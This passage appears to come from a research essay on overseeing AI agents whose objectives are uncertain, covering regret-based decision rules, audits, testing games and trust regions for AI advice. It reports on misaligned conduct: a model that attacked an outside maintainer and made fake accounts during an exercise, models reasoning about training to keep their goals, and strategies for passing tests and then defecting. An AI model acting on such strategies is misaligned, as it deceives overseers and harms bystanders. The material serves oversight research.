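An odd weakness of the regret rule is that an option the overseer would never choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the company could also quarantine the agent on isolated machines, where researchers would study it. This is worth 40 if the agent has the hidden objective, because the researchers would learn something valuable, and 0 otherwise.

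Adding quarantine raises the best payoff under the hidden objective from 10 to 40, which adds 30 to every other policy's regret under that objective. The largest regrets become 1,040 for light checks, 90 for sampled review, 80 for full review and 100 for quarantine. The company therefore switches from sampled review to full review, although neither policy has changed and it rejects quarantine. Under the averaging or worst-case rule, adding an option that the company rejects never changes its choice.

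One defence of the switch is that the new option shows the company could lose more than it had realised by mishandling an agent with the hidden objective, so it makes sense to take that possibility more seriously. But using the rule in practice then requires a complete list of policies as well as objectives, and a regulator could change the outcome just by proposing an impractical alternative.

### Training against the largest regret

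In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared these rules using mazes like the ones in which a network learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese. They tested the rules for training an AI, not for overseeing one, so nobody had to decide how much to trust a finished agent. The designers knew the goal they wanted, and the difficulty was getting the agent to learn it.

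The agent was a simulated mouse that earned a reward for reaching the cheese. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, but in a small share it was somewhere else. Only this small share could teach the mouse the difference between going to the cheese and going to the corner. After training, the researchers tested the mouse almost entirely on mazes with the cheese outside that corner.

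Ordinary training, like the averaging rule, aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose that 1% of the training mazes are telltale and that rewards are between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of that score may produce this mouse. If 95% of the mazes after training are telltale, and the mouse falls more than 0.5 short of the best reward in each, its average will be more than 0.475 below the best possible.

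Regret-based training adds a second program that picks the training mazes, searching for those in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse trained this way cannot fall far short of that result.

1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single mouse could in principle do the best thing in every maze and have no regret anywhere.
2. If training gets within 0.01 of that ideal, the mouse's average regret is at most 0.01 for any mix of mazes that the second program could choose.
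3. The mix that the mouse meets after training is one of those, so there too it falls at most 0.01 short.

The coding agent's overseer cannot take the first step, because they can't see the objective and so can't avoid regret altogether. Even the best mixture of policies had a maximum regret of 40. The researchers also prove a weaker guarantee for agents that see only part of the situation, which allows an extra shortfall that depends on how much regret is unavoidable.

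The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the mouse might learn to look for the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and might learn to hoard keys. The researchers varied the share of telltale mazes from 10% down to one in 100,000. Each run lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in the mazes with keys.

With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes unless about 10% of the training mazes were telltale. In the dish maze, 1% was enough for it to learn the right goal. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze when 1% of the training mazes were telltale. The most advanced one kept a store of mazes in which the mouse had high regret, made altered copies of them, and calculated the best possible result for each maze exactly. It succeeded in all three kinds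 of maze, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was telltale. Even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training in the dish maze did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps when telltale mazes were very rare.

These methods depend on a good estimate of regret. A developer may not know the best possible result for a maze, and then has to use the mouse's best result so far. In the key maze, this estimate was often too low because the mouse had rarely done well in telltale mazes. Its regret there looked small when it was large, and the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training. An overseer could make the same mistake by underestimating how well the best policy would do against a hidden objective.

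### Why training for the worst payoff failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training for the best worst-case payoff. They kept the same methods but had the second program look for mazes where the mouse's reward was lowest. Mice trained this way did badly on the telltale mazes and also on the ordinary ones, which every other method had handled well.

The program had found mazes that no mouse could solve because walls cut off the cheese. These made up about 80% of the mazes it stored for most training mixes in the corner maze, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes the researchers generated. Such a maze gives zero reward whatever the mouse does, so it is always among the worst cases, but the mouse learns nothing from it. Its regret is also zero, so the regret-based programs soon discarded such mazes.

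The hidden objective in the coding example is a milder case of the same thing. No policy does well under it, so the worst-case rule compares policies only on that column, even though much larger payoffs are possible under other objectives. In the more extreme case of an objective that made every policy equally bad, a company following the worst-case rule would have no reason to prefer one policy to another, but the largest regrets would not change.

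Regret-based training has its own limit, which matters more for oversight. It worked only if the second program could find or create telltale mazes and the reward in them was correct. When the researchers removed all such mazes from training, the mouse learned the right goal only if the second program could move the cheese itself. A developer worried about a hidden objective would need to create situations in which an agent with that objective acts differently from one with the intended objective, and to recognise the difference.

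## Whether testing can reveal the objective

An overseer who uses probabilities has less reason to hedge as the estimate of the agent's objective improves. How much a test improves it depends on how differently agents with different objectives behave in the test. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation for any two objectives, here the hidden and the intended one:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if hidden ÷ chance of this result if intended)

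Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its coding agent has the hidden objective, with the other two objectives in their usual ratio. Suppose also that agents without the hidden objective always pass the test. Light checks are justified only if the probability of the hidden objective falls below the break-even weight of about 1.6%. One passed test is enough if an agent with the hidden objective would fail at least 70% of the time. If such an agent would always pass, the fraction in the formula is one, and the probability stays at 5% however many tests the agent passes.

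A failure can be much more informative than a pass. If agents with the intended objective never fail, a single failure rules that objective out.

### Objectives that training cannot tell apart

Statisticians call an unknown *non-identifiable* if different values of it predict exactly the same data. Suppose a coding agent gives weight *a* to passing tests and weight *b* to meeting the company's needs. In training, any program that did better on one goal also did better on the other by the same amount, so the agent's choices depended only on *a* + *b*. If the data show that the sum is 2, the weights could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. An overseer who began with no reason to expect either weight to be larger would still put the chance that *a* exceeds *b* at 50%, however much of this data they saw. But which weight is larger determines what the agent does when it can pass the tests with a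 program the company cannot use.

The *behavioral selection model* is one way to work out which objectives could underlie the same training record. It treats training as a selection process in which a pattern of reasoning survives if it leads to actions that cause the developer to keep it. Three kinds of motivation do well in this process.

| Family | What it aims at | What it might do in deployment |
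|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Being selected, or something close to that, such as a high reward | Find new ways to score well, including manipulation |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal, for which being selected is a means | Disable oversight or influence how later models turn out |
| Kludge | A bundle of narrow aims that happened to score well | Repeat old shortcuts, but probably not carry out an unfamiliar plan competently |

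Fitness-seekers, kludges and schemers would all cut corners in training whenever that raised the score. An engineer who catches a coding agent fitting its program to the tests therefore learns that it is probably not the intended kind, but not which other kind it is. In the example, fitness-seekers and kludges count as score-seeking and schemers as hidden. Before the discovery, the probabilities are 87.4% for intended, 7.6% for score-seeking and 5% for hidden. If intended agents never cut corners and the others do so equally often, the discovery raises score-seeking to 60% and hidden to 40%. Sampled and full review then have almost the same expected payoff, which a company would miss if it treated the agent as score-seeking because that was the more likely explanation.

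The model leaves out some possible causes of an AI's motives. An AI might change its aims by reflecting on them, or AIs that communicate with one another after deployment might develop new ones. Either could matter more than training does.

### Putting probabilities on a list of objectives

The forecasts that Kokotajlo collected in April 2025 covered six kinds of goal, any of which might feature prominently in a hypothetical advanced AI.

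| Possible goal | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goals written down by the developer | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Goals the developer intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting reinforced | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or generally useful goals such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to at least 250% because an AI can have several prominent goals at once. An overseer therefore cannot use these figures directly in the averaging rule, which needs probabilities that add up to 100%. Dividing each column by its total would meet that requirement, but it would also assume that the AI has just one goal, which none of the forecasters believed. To use the forecasts properly, the overseer would need a probability and a set of payoffs for every combination of goals.

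The forecasters' estimates were closest for an "if-else compromise", in which the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal elsewhere. They gave it 80%, 90% and 80%. Kokotajlo's example is an AI that spends 95% of its time pursuing whatever gets reinforced, and follows its written rules only where they plainly forbid something. If real systems are like this, an overseer who correctly identifies an AI's goal by testing it in one kind of situation may still be wrong about how it acts in another.

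Kokotajlo also suggests a test that could separate two of the goals. A developer could build a *honeypot*, a staged temptation that heavily rewards the AI for something its written rules obviously forbid. An AI that cares most about reinforcement would take the reward, and one that cares most about the rules would refuse it, a difference that ordinary training tasks may never reveal. But a schemer that recognised the honeypot would also refuse, so a refusal would not distinguish it from a rule-follower.

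### Inferring a reward from pairs of outputs

*The Alignment Auditor* estimates an objective from behaviour and tries to measure how much ambiguity remains. In its main experiments, the researchers trained language models to produce less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward, so the true objective was known. The method inferred the objective from pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original.

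1. The method turns each output into a list of numerical features, φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Before seeing any data, it gives every weight a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.
2. It assumes that the trained model's output usually has the higher reward. The chance that output *x* is preferred to output *y* is σ(α θ·(φ(*x*) − φ(*y*))). Here θ is the list of weights, α sets how closely choices follow the reward, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
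3. Bayes' rule combines these into a new distribution over the weights. The researchers split the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

Over the five rounds, the distribution narrowed and its predictions improved. The final estimate picked the trained model's output in about 75% of pairs for a one-billion-parameter model and about 77% for an eight-billion-parameter model. On a separate task, where the trained models had learned to be helpful, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

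The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because exact calculation was impractical and the researchers used an approximation that treats the weights as independent of one another. In the earlier example with weights *a* and *b*, that approximation would make it seem increasingly certain, as data arrived, that each weight was close to 1, even though weights of 2 and 0 would fit the data just as well. Confidence was also only loosely linked to accuracy. Five rounds gave a far narrower distribution than one, but accuracy on pairs was 75.2% instead of 76.0%.

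The method is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its uncertainty about an output's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the output's distance from the training data. The researchers also planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, as a stand-in for shortcuts the model might have learned, and compared three signals for identifying the affected outputs. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks an affected output above a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The scores were 0.55 to 0.58 for the text's toxicity, 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean estimate of the reward, and 0.86 to 0.88 for the spread of the estimates. An auditor who kept only the best estimate would not have the spread, which was the most useful of the three signals.

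The final stage of the audit, however, uses only the best estimate. To check whether the inferred reward was accurate enough to use, the researchers trained the original model on the mean of the distribution and ignored the spread. After two or more rounds of data, this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. After only one round, the new model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". In this small demonstration, the best-estimate rule worked only once there was enough evidence to make the estimate less uncertain.

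All of this depends on the auditor choosing features that can express the real objective. The models were also small, their outputs were about 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and none had a reason to mislead the auditor.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Another way to measure an audit is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and writing code to fit the tests when a programming problem was impossible. The researchers taught each behaviour through either sample conversations that displayed it or documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. These four combinations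 gave 56 models.

The auditor was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while questioning a model, and then it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A separate program counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write the openings of many different texts, had the model continue them outside its usual chat format, and gave the results to the auditor. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal workings did less well. One that pushed the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the model began reporting faults it did not have and the auditor investigated them.

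The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% across all tools for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. For models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The company can use Bayes' rule to apply these rates to its coding agent. Suppose again that the agent has a 5% prior probability of having the hidden objective, that an audit finds the objective, when present, as often as the auditor found planted behaviours, and that the audit never reports the objective in an agent that lacks it.

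| Audit | Success rate | Chance of the hidden objective after a clean audit | Best policy on average |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 3.9% | Sampled review |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 3.3% | Sampled review |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.2% | Sampled review |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 0.7% | Light checks |

The audit's misses were not independent, which limits the value of repeating it. If they had been independent, two clean audits, each with a 58% chance of success, would have left a probability of 0.9%, low enough for light checks. With ordinary chat, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one set of models it found scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16. A company that repeated the audit on one of those models would probably get the same false reassurance. Switching tools was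 much more effective, since the best one found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

The auditor sometimes failed even when it had the right evidence. For the models that fitted code to the tests, one tool detected internal activity connected with the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and it did not work out what the models were doing. It was limited by its ability to form a hypothesis, which a stronger AI might do better.

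### Planted behaviours and real objectives

These success rates are probably too optimistic in some respects. The auditor knew that each model had something to find, whereas a company has to decide whether there is anything to find. The auditor could also succeed with nine wrong answers out of ten. A company with ten suspicions couldn't check them against a known answer, so it would have to investigate each one, and some would be false alarms. If an audit detected the hidden objective 58% of the time but also raised a false alarm about 30% of agents without one, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective only from 5% to about 3.1%.

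Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow extra training used to plant them tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model. A motive that developed gradually throughout training could be spread more widely. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of planted model is most like a future system, so the researchers advise testing audit tools on many kinds.

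Even after identifying a behaviour, an auditor may not know the objective behind it. An auditor can correctly report that a model flatters people without knowing whether it does so from habit, to earn a high rating, or to gain influence over them. The company's payoffs depend on which of these is true. The planted models had also learned not to confess, but the researchers had not given them a larger goal that concealment would serve.

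However, planted behaviours are good evidence that audits can fail, because the researchers knew what they had planted and could count the misses. Nobody can do that for a natural objective. If an audit misses four in ten simple planted behaviours, a company has little reason to treat a clean result as proof that nothing is hidden.

### Testing as a game

An agent with a larger goal might choose how to behave in tests. Economists and computer scientists study this as a game between an overseer and an agent, without assuming anything about how the agent works internally. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real tasks. The agent can comply or defect in each test and task, and the overseer deploys it only if it never defects in a test. The overseer initially thinks there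 is a 50% chance that the agent is misaligned.

If a misaligned agent defected 1% of the time, whatever the situation, it would have almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests. After a clean record, the odds that the agent was misaligned would be lower than 1 to 20,000. If a misaligned agent could always tell a test from a real task, it would comply in every test and defect afterwards, so a clean record would be no evidence that an agent was aligned.

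The middle case, in which the agent can't tell the two apart and remembers nothing between tasks, is more interesting. The agent must use the same probability of defecting, *p*, everywhere. Suppose it gains 1 from each defection after deployment and nothing from complying or from being rejected. Its expected gain with *N* tests is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ × *p* × 10,000

The first factor is the agent's chance of passing, which falls as *p* rises, and the remaining factors give its gain if it passes. The product is largest when *p* = 1/(*N* + 1). At that value, with 1,000 tests, the agent has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it defects in about ten of the 10,000 real tasks on average.

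Adding tests hardly changes how often a misaligned agent passes. With 10,000 tests, it would defect more rarely and still pass 37% of the time. The overseer's estimate after a clean record would be the same in both cases, about a 27% chance of misalignment, but a misaligned agent that passed would defect only about once in deployment. The extra tests make the agent safer without giving the overseer more information about its objective, so a policy based only on the estimate would miss their main benefit. With 1,000 tests, an agent would not defect at all if it gained slightly more than a thousandth as much from complying in deployment as from defecting.

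Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, prove that with enough tests, an overseer who can commit in advance to a testing plan can screen out misaligned agents, or discipline those that get through, as thoroughly as desired. The overseer needs no power to punish the agent or limit its options, but must keep the agent from knowing whether a task is real or a test. If the overseer cannot commit to a plan, testing helps only if the agent also forgets its earlier tasks.

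### When extra tests add nothing

A real agent may notice a detail that reveals its situation. Chen and colleagues find that testing can still screen out misaligned agents when the agent has partial information of this kind. Kovařík and colleagues use a version of the same model to show that the type of information matters. In their version, each task either gives the agent no information or reveals its situation with certainty.

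Suppose the agent can never recognize a test but can recognize 1% of real tasks. It can then comply whenever it is unsure and defect only when it is certain that the task is real. It would pass every test and then defect in about 100 of the 10,000 tasks, ten times as many as when it could never tell the two apart. More tests would not catch it, and they would make waiting for certainty more attractive because defecting while unsure would become riskier. With 1,000 tests, waiting is the agent's best strategy if it can recognize more than about 0.1% of real tasks.

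The opposite case is better for the overseer. If the agent can often recognise a test but can never be certain that a task is real, it complies in the tests it recognises and treats everything else as its best opportunity. The overseer can then catch it only with tests it doesn't recognise, so a suite of 1,000 tests of which it recognises 990 is about as useful as ten disguised tests.

An overseer would therefore gain more by finding out what distinguishes real work from tests than by running more tests of the same kind. To reduce the difference, the overseer could limit deployment to tasks that resemble the tests, or draw the tests from real work if that work is safe to stage.

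Kovařík and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such simple models. An aligned agent can make a mistake that looks like defection, and a misaligned one can do harm that the overseer fails to recognise, however many tests are run. More realistic versions are also hard to solve. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 decision problems with forgetful agents, some of them about testing AI in simulation. Finding the best strategy in such problems is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny ones. Faster methods found strategies that no small change would improve, but these may fall short of the best. An overseer could therefore easily miscalculate how an agent "should" behave in a realistic set of tests.

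### Reasoning about training and tests

Findings from late 2026 suggest that some models already reason in ways these games assume. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts they reviewed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its present actions might feed into training and change how later models behave. Nobody had prompted it to reason this way, and the test settings did not mention training.

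In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be the developer's. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, so that training would not change those goals. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed from the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. They do not report how often it occurs, and their examples do not show that GLM-5.3 has a hidden objective. Good behaviour in training is informative if we assume that an agent with the wrong objective has no reason to hide it and so will sometimes reveal it. The examples weaken that assumption.

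OpenAI has found a related difficulty with *metagaming*, its term for a model reasoning about how someone will score its behaviour. A model can correctly recognise a test of its alignment and still misjudge what the test rewards. For example, it might conclude that it should follow every instruction when the test was meant to see whether it would refuse a dangerous one. In some cases, the reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. To use Bayes' rule, an overseer has to estimate how likely each kind of agent is to pass, which is hard without knowing what the agent thinks is being tested.

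### When a model's answers and actions differ

The simplest test of an objective is to ask the model what it thinks it should do. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave researchers an unusual chance to check how well this works. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was attempting a cybersecurity exercise with internet access when it submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting the code. (According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.)

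In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, and they edited its summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the situation in others.

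With about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When left to continue the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do real harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the researchers found a clear gap in three models.

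Interviewing the model here would have given an overseer the wrong estimate of its objective, although the model may not have been lying. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training might carry over well to answering direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training. If they are right, the model resembles Kokotajlo's if-else compromise, and asking it questions would not reveal the objective it follows on long, difficult tasks.

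Reading the model's reasoning would not have solved the problem either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also often justified itself with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. This was no evidence either way, since a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file. A monitor that accepted the argument would have let the attack through.

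The researchers excluded another model, GPT-6 Astra, from this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in any run, but they think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Good conduct from such a model deserves less weight, because an aligned agent and a cautious misaligned one would both behave well.

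The incident also bears on the payoffs in the coding example. Mythos 5 was apparently trying to complete its assigned exercise, which looks more like score-seeking than a secret plan. Yet the example gives light checks a payoff of 20 with a score-seeking agent, which assumes the agent would do nothing worse than shoddy work. If that payoff were below −170 and the others stayed the same, sampled review would have the higher average even if the hidden objective had zero probability. A company could therefore identify its agent's objective correctly and still wrongly choose light checks because it underestimated what the agent would do to finish a task.

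## How likely alignment must be before an AI's advice is worth following

If tests leave an AI's objective in doubt, a person can still ask for its advice and make the final decision. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) shows how to do this as safely as possible. In this approach, the user limits how far the AI's report can change the decision, whereas Fudenberg and Liang limit what the AI may see or decide.

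In the model, the user doesn't know some fact about the world, such as whether a patient is sick. An adviser with relevant information reports a probability. With a known probability *a*, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports what its information implies. Otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The user chooses a rule for responding to reports that maximises

*a* × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − *a*) × (lowest expected payoff that any pattern of reports could cause)

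This is the contamination formula with 1 − *a* as the reserve weight, except that the worst case now concerns what the adviser reports.

### Capping extreme reports

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always amounts to choosing a *trust region*, a set of reports that the user takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the user acts on the closest safe interpretation, which lies on the region's boundary.

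One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to order more tests for a patient. Half of such patients are sick. The doctor has evidence from an interview, and an AI has separate evidence from an x-ray. Each piece of evidence, taken alone, is equally likely to put the chance of sickness anywhere from 0 to 100%. The right decision is to test the sick and not the healthy, and both mistakes are equally bad. The doctor is right 75% of the time without the AI, and would be right 83.3% of the time with an AI that was certain to be truthful.

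If *a* is 75%, the trust region runs from 36% to 64%. Suppose the AI reports a 99% chance that the patient is sick, but the estimate from the interview alone is 30%. A doctor who took the report at face value would get a combined chance of 98% and order the tests. The cautious doctor treats the report as 64%, gets a combined chance of 43% and does not order them. If the interview estimate were 40%, the combined chance would be 54% and the cautious doctor would order the tests, so the AI's report can change the decision, but only if the interview estimate is high enough.

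Expressed as percentages, the lower end of the region in this example is

100 × [√((1 − *a*)(1 + 2*a*)) − (1 − *a*)] / (2*a*)

for any *a* above one half, and the upper end is 100 minus that. The table shows how the region widens as *a* rises. The last two columns give the chance of a right decision that each doctor can guarantee, whatever a misaligned AI reports.

| Chance the AI is truthful | Reports taken at face value | Guarantee with the trust region | Guarantee if every report is taken at face value |
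|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% only | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 95% | 17% to 83% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% to 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

If catching a sick patient matters more than sparing a healthy one, the whole region moves up and is no longer centred on 50%, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low reports less. This is because a doctor who already leans towards testing reacts less to further news that the patient is sick, which leaves a misaligned AI less to exploit. But the shift can be tiny. When *a* is 75%, making it three times as valuable to catch a sick patient moves the region only from 36.0–64.0% to 36.2–64.1%.

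### Measuring distance by lost payoff

With more than two states, a report is a list of probabilities, and it is less obvious which trusted report is "closest". Dworczak and Smolin use the *Bregman distance*, which here is the payoff a user loses by acting on the wrong belief. Let *U*(*m*) be the expected payoff of a user who has the correct belief *m* and acts on it in the best way. For two states, the distance from *m* to another belief *n* is

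*D*(*m*, *n*) = *U*(*m*) − [*U*(*n*) + *U*′(*n*)(*m* − *n*)]

The expression in square brackets is the payoff from acting on *n* when the correct belief is *m*. As a function of *m*, it is a straight line that touches the curve *U* at *n*, because the expected payoff of any fixed way of acting is linear in the probability of each state. With more states, the slope *U*′ becomes a list of slopes, one for each state.

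In the doctor's case *U*(*m*) = 1 − *m* + *m*², and the distance is (*m* − *n*)². Suppose the x-ray really implies a 10% chance of sickness. If a misaligned AI reports 99% and the doctor believes it, the chance of a right decision falls by 0.89², or 79 percentage points. If the doctor caps the report at 64%, it falls by 0.54², or 29 points. But if the x-ray really implies 99% and the AI truthfully reports that, capping the report at 64% lowers the chance of a right decision by 12 points.

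The user moves any report outside the region to the nearest trusted belief, so that a truthful report loses as little as possible. A hostile adviser looks for the trusted belief farthest from the truth.

### Why the best rule has this form

The proof rests on the fact that a misaligned adviser can send any report it likes.

1. Take the set of all responses that the user might give to some report. The adviser can trigger any of them, so the worst case depends only on which responses are in the set, not on which report leads to which.
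2. The user can therefore match reports to responses with only the truthful adviser in mind, giving each report the best response in the set.
3. Every response in the set should be the best one for some belief. If it isn't, the user can replace it with another that does better in every state.
4. The beliefs for which these responses are best form the trust region. A report inside it gets its own best response, and a report outside it gets the best of those available, which is the response for the nearest trusted belief.

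The region also needs no gaps. If the doctor already trusts reports of 40% and 60%, trusting 50% as well does not let a hostile AI do more harm, because one of the other two reports always does at least as much damage. With two states, the region is therefore an interval. With more states, it is still in one piece but can have a complicated shape, and Dworczak and Smolin do not expect a manageable formula for the general case.

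The remaining choice is the region's size. A larger region raises the payoff if the adviser is truthful and lowers it if the adviser is hostile, and *a* determines the weight of each effect.

### A rule the user has no reason to break

Some cautious plans are hard to stick to. The company that rolled a die to choose between sampled and full review wanted to change its plan once it saw the roll. A doctor with a trust region doesn't have this problem, because capping the report is also the best response to a hostile AI that is doing as much damage as it can.

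If 1,000 doctors each have one patient and a separate AI, and 750 of the AIs are truthful, about 270 of the truthful AIs will report a chance of sickness above 64%. Those reports average 82%, so about 222 of the 270 patients are sick. Half of the 250 hostile AIs see an x-ray that suggests the patient is probably healthy, and they also report a chance above 64%. About 31 of those 125 patients are sick. In total, about 253 of the 395 patients with reports above the cap are sick, and the cap is equal to this true rate of sickness, 64%.

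A clever hostile AI would also spread out its reports, sending more near 100% than near 64%, so that the rate was 64% at every level above the cap. A doctor who knew this and applied Bayes' rule would treat every report above 64% as 64%. Reports between 36% and 64% would come only from truthful AIs, so the doctor could take them at face value.

Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *saddle point*. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the doctor doesn't need to make a binding promise to follow the rule. The doctor would also gain nothing from learning the hostile AI's strategy before choosing a response. Dworczak and Smolin prove that a saddle point exists whenever the possible reports and the user's possible private evidence are finite in number, and they construct one for the two-state case with a continuous range of reports. They also prove that any rule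 in a saddle point is optimal, so one can show that a proposed cap is optimal by finding a hostile strategy that makes the cap the right response to every report.

The argument works only if the AI does not know the doctor's private evidence. An AI that knew the interview had been inconclusive could lie only about the patients for whom a lie would do the most harm, so in this model the doctor should never share that evidence with the AI.

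### How low the probability can be

With two states, the advice is worthless if *a* is one half or less, because a hostile adviser can then send enough false reports to cancel the true ones. At exactly one half, it does this by reporting "sick" whenever a truthful adviser would report "healthy", and vice versa.

With more states, advice can be useful at much lower probabilities of alignment. Suppose that one of ten software modules contains a fault, that each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and that engineers have time to inspect only one. An AI that knows where the fault is tells them which module to inspect. If *a* is 20%, the AI is probably misaligned, but engineers who follow its advice still find the fault at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% if they choose at random.

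Hearing "module 3" would be uninformative only if the AI were equally likely to name module 3 whichever module was faulty. If this were true of every module, the ten chances of being named would add up to 100%. But a truthful AI names whichever module is faulty, so each of these chances must be at least *a*, and they can add up to 100% only if *a* is 10% or less. If *a* is above 10%, a hostile AI can't hide all the truthful AI's information, because it has to spread its lies over nine wrong answers.

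Dworczak and Smolin prove that for *N* states the threshold always lies between 1/*N* and one half, and that any value in this range is possible. The threshold depends on how well the adviser can tell the states apart. If the AI could tell only whether the fault was in the first five modules or the last five, a hostile AI could just name the wrong half, and the threshold would go back up to 50%. The threshold can also be 50% with any number of states if every belief the adviser might hold has an exact opposite that it could report instead.

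Above these thresholds, advice has some guaranteed value, provided that every bit of information is useful to the user, but that value may be small. When *a* is 60%, the doctor's guarantee is only 0.3 percentage points higher than without the AI. If consulting the AI took time worth one percentage point of accuracy, *a* would have to be about 70% for consulting it to be worthwhile.

### All or nothing with two options

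A user with only two options and no private evidence can usually only follow every report or ignore them all. Suppose the company with the coding agent can choose only light checks or sampled review. A second AI audits the agent and, if truthful, correctly reports whether the agent has the intended objective or the score-seeking one.

Weighted by the probabilities of the two objectives, sampled review loses *L* = 0.92 × 20 = 18.4 points compared with light checks if the agent has the intended objective, and gains *G* = 0.08 × 40 = 3.2 if it is score-seeking. Dworczak and Smolin show that the company should follow the auditor only if *a* is above

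(larger of *L* and *G*) / (*L* + *G*)

which is 18.4/21.6, or about 85%. Following a truthful auditor, like using a perfect test, would add only 3.2 points to the average payoff of 93.6 from light checks. Following a hostile one would lower it to 75.2, so the auditor has to be very trustworthy.

When the auditor reports a score-seeking agent, the company gets the best guarantee by either always or never choosing sampled review, because the guaranteed payoff is linear in the probability of choosing it. At *a* = 90%, always choosing sampled review after such a report adds 1.04 points to the guarantee, and choosing it half the time adds 0.52. At 80%, always choosing it subtracts 1.12 points, and choosing it half the time subtracts 0.56.

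The doctor also has only two options, but the interview makes a graded response to each report possible. The report changes how strong the interview evidence must be before the doctor orders tests. For instance, a report of 64% lowers the threshold from 50% to 36%. The company has no evidence of its own to weigh against the auditor's report.

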